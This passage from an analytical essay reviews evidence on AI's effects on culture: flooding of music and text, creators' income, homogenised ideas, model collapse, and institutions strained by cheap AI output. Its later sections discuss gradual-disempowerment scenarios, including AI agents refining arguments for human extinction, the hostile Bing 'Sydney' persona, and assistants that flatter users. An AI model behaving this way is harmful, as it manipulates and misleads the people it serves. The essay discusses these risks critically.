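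The same data give a rough idea of whether human musicians are releasing less. In November 2025, Deezer received about 50,000 AI tracks a day, or 34% of the total (Deezer, 2025), which leaves about 97,000 others. By April 2026, AI tracks had risen to almost 75,000 a day, or 44% (TechCentral.ie, 2026), which leaves about 95,000. That difference is small enough to be due to rounding, so the figures don't show a decline. AI tracks seem to have added to the human ones instead of replacing them, although some of the "human" tracks may be AI-made songs that the detector missed.

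### Text, books, images and video

Web articles show much the same gap between production and attention. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, a 2025 study by the marketing firm Graphite, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles. The AI share reached about half in late 2024 and then levelled off. In Graphite's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones, so a measured share of 50% would mean a true share of about 48%. But those tests used unedited AI text, and AI drafts that a person has rewritten are harder to detect. Graphite also found that 86% of the articles ranking in Google's search results were human-written.

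False alarms matter much more when AI text is rare. Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found that about 9% of 186,000 newspaper articles were at least partly AI-generated. If a detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, those errors would account for nearly half of that 9%. Russell and colleagues used a different detector, Pangram, which has done much better in independent tests. Of the 100 flagged articles they checked by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI.

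AI-generated books are harder to count. In 2023, Amazon began asking self-publishing authors to disclose AI-generated text and limited each to three new titles a day, far more than a human novelist could write. But it did not show the disclosures to readers, so outsiders have to use detectors or guess from the number of new titles.

For images, the best evidence comes from a marketplace where human-made and AI-generated work compete for the same buyers. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a stock-image site that began to accept AI-generated images. The number of images for sale rose sharply, buyers bought more images, and sellers who didn't use AI became less active. AI displaced human work in this market, where customers mostly want a usable picture and have little reason to care who made it.

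The data on video is weaker. Kapwing (2025), a video-editing company, opened a new YouTube account for its *AI Slop Report* and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. A new account has no viewing history, so this measures what YouTube shows new users more than what regular users watch. The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication, compares unheard AI songs to videos from OpenAI's generator Sora, which could also produce far more than people wanted to watch.

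People can also produce less culture for reasons that have little to do with AI. Luminate counted 517 US television premieres in the first half of 2026, down from 930 in 2022. AI probably didn't cause most of that decline, because it couldn't make a watchable series for most of the period. New shows also compete with older ones, which get nearly four times as many streaming hours as the platforms' original titles.

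### Who has lost income?

Freelance marketplaces record each job and payment, so their data are more reliable than surveys asking people whether AI has hurt them. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses records from Upwork, a large freelance site, to compare writers, editors and similar freelancers with people in less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT came out. Those in the exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Image generators had a somewhat larger effect on designers and illustrators. An excellent record on the site did not protect freelancers from these losses.

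These losses are modest, but they appeared within months, when the tools were far worse than they are now. The study can't show whether the freelancers found clients elsewhere.

Translators have faced this problem for longer. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared parts of the United States where Google Translate use grew at different rates. Where use rose by one more percentage point, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that without machine translation, there would have been about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Employment kept growing for much of that time, so most of these are jobs that were never created. Few of them can be due to chatbots, which arrived only at the end of the period.

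Surveys suggest larger losses. In early 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union, asked its members about generative AI, and 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to it. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, and some may wrongly blame AI, since clients rarely explain why they stop hiring someone. But data from marketplaces like Upwork leave out work from the publishers and agencies that give illustrators many of their best commissions. The true effect could easily lie between the two kinds of estimate.

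Musicians' visible losses to AI on streaming services are small. The campaign group SlopTracker claims that 49 AI uploaders have taken about $2.5 million from real musicians, or about $51,000 per uploader (Tubefilter, 2026). When a service divides a fixed pool of money, every payment for an AI track leaves less for everyone else, even if the listener would not have played a human song instead.

The pool is very large, though. If AI tracks took 0.3% of it, a musician who earns $20,000 a year from streaming would lose $60. Revenue per stream fell by about 30% between 2017 and 2023, according to the consultancy Bain, mostly before AI could make good songs. But the number of streams more than quadrupled over the same period, so total revenue nearly tripled.

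Industry projections are much gloomier. Deezer cites a study by the authors' and composers' federation CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy that puts nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028. The figure is not a forecast of what creators will lose, and Deezer says the effect on its own royalties has been minimal.

Streaming data leave out commissions, which are an important part of musicians' income. If an advertiser uses AI to generate a jingle, or a games studio uses it for background music, a composer loses a commission. AI also competes best for this work, because the customer often just needs something suitable and cheap. *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Suno, the best-known song generator, made about $150 million in 2025. That is sixty times SlopTracker's figure for what the 49 uploaders took, so selling a song generator currently looks more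 lucrative than uploading generated songs.

### Can audiences tell, and do they care?

Most people can't reliably recognise good AI work. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% failed to tell which two of three songs were AI-made. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, so a success rate of 3% is much worse than guessing. Perhaps the songs were misleading examples, or many people answered that they didn't know. Either way, a test with three songs is weak evidence about music in general.

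A larger experiment with poetry found a similar but smaller effect. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by well-known poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The participants correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, people who didn't know who had written the poems preferred the AI ones, while people told that a poem was AI-generated rated it lower.

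The readers were not poetry experts, and Porter and Machery suspect they liked the AI poems because the poems were easier to understand. A poem by T. S. Eliot may need several readings, and people in an online experiment have little reason to reread it. So the result is better evidence about casual reading than about what devoted readers would choose.

Labels also affect how people judge pictures. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they said they couldn't tell it from human work. People also judged the same human-made picture to be more creative when they had compared it with AI art. This supports Spotify's prediction that abundant AI music will make listeners value human artistry more.

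People's opinions of a work may not predict how much they will pay for it. The economist Martin Abel and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, and told half of their readers that Brown had written it. Readers who knew it was AI-generated rated it more predictable and less authentic. But when the story broke off halfway, they gave up as much of their payment to read the ending as the other readers did. People might still refuse to buy a whole book by AI, since someone can be curious about an ending without being loyal to the author.

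In this year's Deezer survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated songs, and 61% would listen to one out of curiosity. Respondents were more tolerant of AI as an assistant. While 45% found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce or mix a track, 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to use it to create a whole track with little human involvement.

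American opinion has turned quickly against AI music. The share who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. If this trend continues, human musicians may keep their audience for a long time, but only where listeners can find out who made the music.

### When making it was the point

AI has also disrupted some volunteer communities in ways that play counts and sales figures don't measure. For years, volunteers have rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs, a slow process called decompilation. The work suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original game. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to do what had once taken teams of volunteers years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) reported that month that the hobbyist site decomp.dev had announced it was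 closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

On the first of the four measures, decompilation is thriving. Players are getting more rebuilt games and getting them sooner, and some never cared how the code was produced. But for many volunteers, decompiling games was also a reason to learn a difficult skill and spend their evenings with people who shared it. A beginner who spends a month on one function has less to be proud of if an AI agent could have finished it overnight.

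Historical ciphers are a similar case. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ones, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, according to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Historians can now read letters that nobody could read before, and AI let people like Church take part, but amateurs who had hoped to solve those ciphers by hand have lost the chance.

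Chess survived the arrival of superhuman programs, and two people can always start another game. These hobbies may be more vulnerable because they depend on unsolved problems, which can run out. Hobbyists could set one another new ciphers, but they would lose the chance to be the first person in two centuries to read a letter. Mathematicians face a similar problem, and their careers are also at stake.

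*Memetic Capture* calls the general process "participation displacement", which happens when AI replaces the people with whom others develop their ideas and values. The paper applies the term mainly to AI companions and tutors, but it also fits hobby communities well. The two cases above are too few to show how common such losses are. Both involve tasks with answers that a computer or a reader can check, and an amateur choir or a life-drawing class is at much less risk.

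### More people making things

Cheap tools also let more people create. Stanciuc reports that more than 100 million people have used Suno, by the company's own count, and about 2 million pay for it. Someone who can't sing or play an instrument can now write lyrics for a friend's retirement party and hear them as a finished song that evening. Most of this activity probably never reaches a streaming service, so Deezer's figures don't include it, though the songs may matter a great deal to the few people who hear them.

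However, using Suno once is a very weak form of making music. Typing a sentence and accepting the first result is substitute use, in which AI produces most of the work. Complement use, in which AI assists with work that a person still produces, is more plausibly human creation. Popular statistics often combine the two. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, found that 86% of 16,000 creators used creative generative AI. That figure could include both a photographer who removes a lamp post from a wedding picture and someone who generates the whole picture.

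Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. In *Generative AI, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an online art site. Artists who took up image generators produced about 25% more work, and each viewer became about 50% more likely to mark a work as a "favourite". Artists who had original ideas and could pick out the best results gained the most. The average work became less novel, however, which raises a separate worry about diversity.

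The artists in Zhou and Lee's study had chosen to adopt AI and were already posting art before they did. The study therefore supports the claim that AI helps existing artists make more, but it can't show how many newcomers will keep going. A teenager who starts with generated songs might take up the guitar to get more control over the sound, or might never see a reason to. To find out, researchers would need to follow beginners for several years and count how many are still making things after the novelty has worn off.

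## Could culture stop developing, or stop serving people?

Zhou and Lee found that artists who took up image generators made more pictures, but that the average picture became less novel. If AI makes people's work more alike in general, culture might develop more slowly because people would have fewer unusual attempts to build on. A separate worry is that culture could keep changing, perhaps faster than ever, but stop serving people because ideas would no longer need them to spread. Experiments support part of the first argument, although the effect depends heavily on how people use AI. The second argument is mostly about much more capable AI, so there is little evidence for or against it.

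### How copying produces progress

Nobody could invent the modern violin from scratch. But an apprentice who copies a master's violin will occasionally make a slightly better one, which the next apprentices can copy. Researchers call this build-up of skill and knowledge over generations cumulative cultural evolution. It depends on cultural variance, which is how much people differ in what they make and think, because people can select improvements only if some attempts turn out unusually well.

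The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a mathematical model of this process in 2004, and used it to explain how people in Tasmania could have lost skills that their ancestors had. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, add AI to Henrich's model. Each learner copies the most skilled person they can find. Learners typically fall short by an amount α (alpha), the average error. But their results also scatter by an amount β (beta), so a few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied. If all N people in a population copy the best one, the best skill changes each generation by about

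−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. It appears because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional result, though each doubling of the group adds only about 0.7β. Skill builds up if the total is positive and decays if it is negative. A generation is one round of learning, so even a single class of students could count as one.

In Zhong and colleagues' main comparison, using AI as a complement cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while using it as a substitute, which leaves most of the work to AI, cuts both by 50%. The table applies these cuts to an illustrative case of 1,000 people with an error of 5 and a spread of 1.

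| | No AI | Complement use | Substitute use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learner, compared with the person copied | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Best learner, compared with the person copied | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| Change in the best skill after ten generations | +25 | +31 | +12 |
| Change in the best skill per generation if the error is 8 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Complement use speeds up progress in this example because it removes a lot of error but very little spread. Substitute use halves both, so it halves the rate at which a skill improves or dies out. If the error is 8, people without AI gradually lose the skill, and substitute use slows the loss. If the error is 12, the skill decays with complement use, substitute use or no AI, though slightly less with substitute use than with complement use. AI therefore doesn't always hold culture back in this model, and it does the most harm where people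 were already improving quickly thanks to a wide spread of results.

### Why people might choose slower progress

Substitute use gives the best average result straight away, so a writer gains by switching to it. One writer's switch hardly affects anyone else, but if everyone switches, the best work improves half as fast. Zhong and colleagues assume that people tend to copy the AI habits of others who are doing better. Under this assumption, substitute use eventually takes over from any starting point in a population where everyone mixes freely.

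The damage takes a while to appear in the simulations. When 10% of people started out using AI, the population that used it as a substitute was ahead at first, but the population that used it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations. The timing depends a lot on the starting conditions. If everybody uses AI from the beginning and the other settings stay the same, then by the formula, the crossover comes in the second generation.

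Zhong and colleagues suggest that separate groups could protect variety. If some orchestras, laboratories or countries mostly learn from their own members, the groups that rely on substitute use fall behind, and people elsewhere copy the habits of the more successful groups. In one simulation of three groups, complement use prevailed when 85% of encounters were within a group. In a larger set of runs with different settings, the figure had to be above about 90%, which would be hard to reach in a culture connected by the internet.

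The groups that keep out substitute use still progress more slowly than they would have without AI. In the larger set of runs, complement use halves the spread, so the formula gives progress of about 1.1 per generation, compared with 0.2 for substitute use and 2.7 without AI.

People may also have stronger reasons to avoid substitute use than the model assumes. In pop music and fiction, a few hits earn most of the money, so ambitious people care more about their chance of an exceptional result than about their average one. In the example above, someone trying to beat the current best by 2 points is about seven times as likely to succeed without AI as with substitute use, and about fifteen times as likely with complement use. Substitute use should therefore spread faster in routine work, such as writing product descriptions, than among people trying to write a great novel.

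If substitute use also let people complete two rounds of learning in the time of one, progress in the example would return to 2.5. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and that better AI might arrive before culture stalls. But the formula assumes that each learner's result is independent. If 1,000 people consult the same AI and their work varies only as much as that of 100 independent people, progress drops from 2.5 to 0.2, even if nothing else changes.

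The original model is also in some doubt. Zhong and colleagues concede that researchers often cite it but rarely test it directly. Under its formula, larger populations should have more complex technology, other things being equal. But one of the articles they cite, by Aoki, is about the absence of a correlation between population size and the number of tools among hunter-gatherers.

### Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

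*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Doshi and Hauser asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but the public gets a narrower range of stories.

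Other early studies compared human writing with text that AI produced alone. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much to the variety of the collection as each essay by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. These comparisons show what would happen if people had AI do all their writing, but they provide little evidence about people who use AI for part of it, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) also points out.

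In a more recent experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) compared two ways of using AI. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone. Others received five AI-written metaphors, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphor first, and AI then suggested ways to explain it.

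Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. Among native English speakers, the metaphors' average similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.46, where 1 means identical. When people thought of the metaphor themselves and AI helped with the explanation, the explanations became more alike, but the variety of the metaphors did not detectably change. This fits the distinction between complement and substitute use, and suggests that AI can standardise how people express ideas without making the ideas more alike.

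Non-native speakers wrote a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they drew on expressions from other languages. This advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas, but it remained when AI only helped with explanations. Variety was greatest among people who worked with the AI in their own language. That last result is tentative because participants chose which language to use, but it suggests that if everybody brainstorms with AI in English, a culture could lose variety that translation tools would otherwise help to share.

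The experiment also helps test the model's assumption about quality. Similarity doesn't measure β, since a thousand very different stories could all be mediocre. Ratings from 351 people who didn't know how the metaphors were written are more relevant. For native speakers, AI ideas raised ratings of novelty and surprise by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and 4.5 points near the top. Non-native speakers gained only near the bottom.

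AI therefore narrowed the gap between weak and strong work, as Zhong and colleagues assume. Their model also predicts that the best work will be worse than it would have been without AI. The experiment doesn't show that, since strong work by native speakers got better. But it can't rule out the prediction, because the top tenth of a few hundred metaphors is a poor guide to the one exceptional work that later artists copy.

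### Who should go first?

Dong and Yakura recommend that people come up with ideas before AI gets involved. However, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) found that who writes the final version can matter more. The researchers collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, with 50 answers per task for each way of working. One task asked why the stars might be vanishing from the sky one by one. In the paper's examples, people blamed an artist, a cloud and energy-sucking aliens, while all three AI answers involved dark matter.

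When AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the answers. The two experiments' results may differ because the AI was easier to copy in Dong and Yakura's. Their participants could submit a suggested metaphor almost unchanged because it was a single line, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to turn an idea into an answer of their own.

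The share of people using AI also matters. Nguyen and colleagues measure variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen works. If a share x of people use AI, that average is

(1 − x)² × human–human difference + x² × AI–AI difference + 2x(1 − x) × human–AI difference

Early use of AI can make a culture more varied even if universal use would make it less so. In a hypothetical example, two human works differ by 1 on average, two AI-assisted works by 0.6, and a human and an AI-assisted work by 1.1. When 20% of people use AI, the average difference between works rises slightly, from 1 to 1.02, because AI-assisted works differ more from human works than human works do from each other. The average falls to 0.95 when half of people use AI and to 0.6 when everyone does. A study of early adopters could therefore easily miss the eventual loss of variety.

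Real adoption may not follow this curve. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the effect by mixing answers from separate groups, so nobody in the experiment was reacting to a world full of AI-assisted work. People who see too many stories about dark matter might write about something else.

### Can prompts or newer models restore variety?

Some of AI's lack of variety comes from asking it the same question in the same way. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people for ten ideas each for fitness products, and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for ten in each of 99 separate sessions. They sorted the products by purpose, appeal and form. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and the AI's covered 89.

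Deng and colleagues then told the AI to answer as a different person in each session. When it played famous fitness entrepreneurs, its ideas covered 164 combinations. When it played randomly chosen ordinary characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, its ideas covered 208, the same as people's. Ordinary characters probably worked better because their lives had less in common. In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues also had the AI list short ideas and make them more distinct before developing them. With both techniques, its ideas were more varied than people's.

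Dong and Yakura had much less success with this approach. They gave three AI models the backgrounds of their human participants, and every set of AI metaphors was less varied than every human set. Making the models' word choices more random helped only up to a point, and the one setting that went further turned about one word in seven into gibberish. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that AI product ideas were still more alike than human ones when the AI played a character.

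Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure similarity. Most of them use software that scores how similar two texts are, and different ideas can score as similar because their wording is similar. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope score as very similar largely because both descriptions mention sensors and an app. They estimate that the difference between people and AI looks two to three times as large with such scores as it does with their categories. The studies also used different tasks, so better measurement might not remove the disagreement entirely.

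Newer models can produce less varied ideas than older ones. Deng and colleagues compared the first ideas from groups of ten people with those from groups of ten AI sessions. People's ideas covered about 14 categories, GPT-4o's about 9, and those of the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol only about 4. The researchers suggest that training a model towards a single preferred answer could be the cause. Such training may make the model more useful to each person but its answers to different people more alike.

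Using several AI models could help. In most of the settings Nguyen and colleagues tested, a mixture of five models and various characters preserved more variety. But different models often produce similar ideas. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made individual ideas more novel, yet the models' answers still clustered around digital technology.

The results are more encouraging in data analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent made 20 attempts. Codex tried about as many analyses as a sample of 20 human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many. No AI analysis exactly matched a human one. But Codex's analyses resembled one another more than the human ones did, and both agents rarely looked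 beyond a narrow set of countries.

These experiments show that people can get varied answers from AI if they make the effort. Most people have little reason to, because a person who wants one good product idea doesn't benefit from other people getting different ones. AI companies could build variety into their products, but they also have little reason to if customers prefer the answer that most people like best.

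There is less evidence from outside experiments. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, in which scientists who used AI tools were more productive but science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. This could be because AI suggests similar topics, or because it works best in fields that already have plenty of data. Nguyen and colleagues cite another study, in which people's work stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. If that effect lasts, removing the tools would not be enough to restore variety. No experiment has yet followed learners long enough to show whether the best work improves more slowly.

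### When AI learns from AI

AI models could lose variety in a similar way. *The convergence paradox* describes model collapse as the narrowing of a model's output when developers train it on material from earlier models. Rare things disappear first. Suppose that 1 song in 1,000 is in an unusual style, and a model learns this proportion perfectly. If it generates 1,000 songs, there is a 37% chance that none will be in that style. In that case, a new model trained only on those songs could not learn the style. If each new model trains only on 1,000 songs from the one before, there is about an 84% chance that the style will have vanished after ten rounds.

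Mixing in human work can prevent this. If developers keep the original 1,000 human songs in every training set, the unusual style can't disappear completely. It could still become very rare if they keep adding AI songs, so developers also need to stop the human share from shrinking too far, which requires knowing which songs people made. Models also need new human work to keep up with new styles, because an archive contains only what people have already done.

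AI-generated data can also be useful if something outside the model checks it. A program can test whether code runs or whether a proof is correct, and developers can discard the failures. This filtering adds information that the model lacked. Filtering works less well for poems, where the check would be human taste or another model's imitation of it.

Model collapse is therefore a risk that developers can manage, and they seem to have managed it so far. AI has kept improving rapidly even though it has written about half of new web articles since late 2024. A model can still become less varied as it becomes more capable, as GPT-5.6 Sol's narrower first ideas show, but Deng and colleagues suspect that its later training caused this, not collapse. The more serious long-term problem would be if people stopped making unusual work because nobody paid for it or noticed it, since archives could not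 supply work that was never made.

### What if AI makes its own discoveries?

AI can produce knowledge that no person had, so Zhong and colleagues' assumption that it helps people copy the best human work but adds nothing better no longer fits every field. The assumption was a reasonable simplification for early chatbots. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes the strategies of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as alien to human culture, because its 37th move in one game was so unconventional. In 2026, AI also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

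Discoveries like these could outweigh the lost variance. In the example with an error of 5, using AI as a substitute slows progress by about 1.2 points per generation compared with no AI. If AI's discoveries added more than that, the population would progress faster than it would without AI, even though its members had become more alike. But people who used AI as a complement could build on the same discoveries, so they might still do best.

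In Go and mathematics, AI can try strange ideas and keep the ones that work, because it can check whether a move wins or a proof is valid. Much of culture has no such test. Zhong and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most where the goal is well defined, and see more danger in open-ended fields where progress means finding new things to value. A computer can't check whether a new kind of novel is worth having. People have to read it, argue about it and perhaps change their minds.

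Some convergence is also harmless or even useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups, with no contact between them, invented surprisingly similar category systems. Scientists often make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Mathematics loses nothing if everyone adopts the same correct proof, but a hundred similar novels are a bigger loss because readers want different things and nobody knows in advance which unusual novel will start a new genre.

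AI discoveries could therefore keep culture developing, at least in science and technology. But if AI makes the discoveries and other AI systems build on them, culture might progress very quickly while people understand and influence less and less of it.

### Ideas that no longer need people

For most of history, an idea could spread only if people carried it. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that live on human hosts. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, benefit their hosts, while others exploit them. An idea that badly damaged the people who held it tended to die out with them or lose ground to the ideas of more successful communities. The Shakers, for example, are a Christian sect that requires celibacy. They can survive only by attracting outsiders, and they have dwindled to a handful of members.

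This limit never guaranteed that culture would be good for people. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China because it crippled women without destroying the society that practised it. But the limit did rule out some of the worst possibilities, because a movement that wanted humanity to die out would lose its members if they acted on their beliefs.

AI could weaken this limit because it can create, remember and pass on ideas by itself. AI agents could keep refining arguments for human extinction and tailoring them to new readers, whatever had happened to previous believers. Kulveit and colleagues think ideologies hostile to people could then last longer and do more harm. To be dangerous, though, such an ideology would still need to persuade people or be adopted by AI systems with real power, rather than just circulate among chatbots.

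Kulveit and colleagues also expect faster cultural change. People learned to recognise spam and online scams over many years, partly by seeing others fall for them. AI could test thousands of versions of a story or conspiracy theory and find the most compelling one before people learned to resist the first. Opting out could also become harder. If friends, schools and employers all communicate through AI assistants, someone without one might be at a disadvantage, like someone who goes to court without a lawyer.

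They give one early example of a pattern that spread partly through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

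The example shows that a pattern can enter later AI models without anyone intending it. *Memetic Capture* makes the stronger claim that the AI training loop, not humans, propagated Sydney. But people spread the pattern by sharing the conversations, which they found funny or disturbing, and companies have since largely contained it by training their products not to behave that way. Sydney would be a better example if AI systems had spread the pattern among themselves after people had lost interest.

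Kulveit and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which culture changes too fast for people to follow, and networks of AI systems use people as a resource in ideological battles that those people barely understand. This would be absolute disempowerment in culture. Relative disempowerment seems much easier to reach from the current situation.

### A loss that people might not notice

*Memetic Capture* argues that cultural disempowerment is harder to recognise than the loss of a job, because culture shapes the values people would use to judge it. Someone who grows up with AI companions might not miss human friendship, just as few people today miss the village storytelling that television replaced. Consumer boycotts and elections would offer little protection, because people would see nothing to object to.

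The paper uses the term "memetic capture" for a process in which AI takes over how communities create, choose, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer responds to people and they can't tell. Besides participation displacement, it describes AI making more of the culture and AI deciding what reaches each person. Any of the three could happen without the others. A teenager might listen only to human musicians, but hear only those an algorithm picked and discuss them only with a chatbot.

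*Memetic Capture* also treats culture as the starting point for other failures. People's values influence how they vote, and their votes influence how governments regulate AI. If people stopped caring about human control, they might elect governments that gave up that control. This is plausible, but AI's effects also influence people's values. People who lose their jobs to AI may come to value human work more, and American opinion has already turned against AI music.

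The claim that people wouldn't notice if culture stopped serving them is hard to test. If unhappiness with AI culture counts as evidence of harm, and happiness as evidence that people have been captured, then nothing could count against the theory. A better test would be to ask people to give up an AI companion for three months and see whether they wanted it back. Researchers could also ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome, then compare the answers with how they actually changed. Neither test is perfect, but both could produce results the researchers didn't expect.

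The paper proposes intervening before capture happens. Citizens chosen partly by lottery would set binding cultural priorities, and companies would need approval before releasing new kinds of cultural AI. Small cultural communities would have guaranteed seats. These measures would give people a say they might otherwise lose, but they would also give public bodies considerable power over art and conversation. A government could use the approval requirement to suppress unwelcome ideas.

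### Can audiences keep culture on their side?

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that people will still choose what to read, watch and believe, even if AI makes nearly all of it, just as a restaurant's customers influence the menu without cooking. If people have most of the money, companies will compete to make things they like, and an ideology that calls for their deaths will have trouble attracting followers. People also learn from one another, so they will copy those who use AI well and flourish, rather than those who fall for manipulative AI and visibly do badly.

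This reply is a good answer to the most extreme scenarios, because people have a strong interest in staying alive and only a very unusual culture would make most of them forget it. It also shows why AI-made culture isn't automatically harmful. A reader who loves an AI-written novel has gained something, and AI could help people understand ideas that would otherwise be beyond them.

The argument that people will copy those who do well is less convincing for slow or hidden harms. Smoking was popular for decades before most people understood how it harmed them, even though smokers and non-smokers lived side by side. Copying successful people works only if the results appear while the choice is still available. If an AI companion takes ten years to damage someone's ability to make friends, and companies release new ones every year, nobody will know which current product to avoid.

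People may also prefer AI that misleads them. An assistant that praises a user's business plan could outsell one that points out its flaws, and governments might favour AI that justifies their policies. Defenders of the thesis think whole ideologies could develop this way, because people like to believe that whatever benefits them is right. Critics expect the market for honest AI to survive, since people need accurate answers about money, health and engineering, but a company could sell an assistant that is accurate on those subjects and still flatters users about their politics.

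Consumer choice does not prevent the loss of variety. In Zhong and colleagues' model, each person is right to use AI as a substitute, yet progress slows. Similarly, Dong and Yakura found that the AI-supplied metaphors that made the collection less varied often earned better ratings. Audiences could reward originality if they noticed the sameness, but each reader sees only a few stories and may find all of them fresh. Editors, prize juries and teachers see many more, so they can more easily notice when writers share the same idea.

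The critics' reply also depends on people still having money to spend. Someone without an income can still watch and listen for hours a day. But advertisers pay for that attention because they expect the viewer to buy something, so audiences can protect culture only if something else protects their incomes.

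## Can institutions built on human effort cope with cheap AI output?

Editors and prize juries can protect a culture's variety only if they can keep up with what people send them. Journals, employers and courts also receive far more than anyone could examine closely. Many have relied, often without planning to, on serious submissions taking work, and AI removes much of that work. This argument requires only that AI make plausible writing easy to produce, not that it replace anybody, unlike the argument about states that stop depending on their citizens.

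### How effort works as a filter

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and half of them are strong candidates. Before AI, 80% of the strong candidates and 20% of the weak ones write a letter tailored to the employer. That makes 50 letters, 40 of them from strong candidates, so an applicant who writes one has an 80% chance of being strong. Once AI makes these letters easy to write, the rates rise to 95% and 90%. The chance then falls to about 51%, barely above the 50% for an applicant picked at random.

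A strong candidate was once 4 times as likely as a weak one to write a tailored letter, but is now only about 1.06 times as likely, so the letters help employers less, though they may be better written than ever. Economists have studied such signals since Michael Spence's work on education in the 1970s. A signal needs to be easier for good candidates to send than for bad ones, or worth more to them. Tailored letters used to meet that condition because people who knew the field and wanted the job found them easier to write.

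The employer can add another test. Suppose a 15-minute interview, which 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones pass, for everyone who sent a letter:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters per 100 applicants | 50 | 92.5 |
| Chance that a letter-writer is strong | 80% | 51% |
| Hours needed to interview every letter-writer | 12.5 | 23 |
| Strong candidates who pass the interview | 32 | 38 |
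| Chance that someone who passes is strong | 94% | 81% |

The interview repairs most of the damage, but the employer has to spend almost twice as many hours on screening, which used to rely on the time applicants put in. The employer also finds six more strong candidates, because fewer of them drop out at the letter stage. Effort was an imperfect filter because it also kept out people who worked night shifts, wrote poorly in English or couldn't afford a lawyer.

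The investment firm Bronte used almost exactly this system. Its co-founder Hempton (2026) explains in *AI and hiring* that the firm gave an interview, usually five minutes long, to everyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and had personalised their CV in any way. This was practical only while most people didn't bother to personalise their CVs.

### A conference doubles in size

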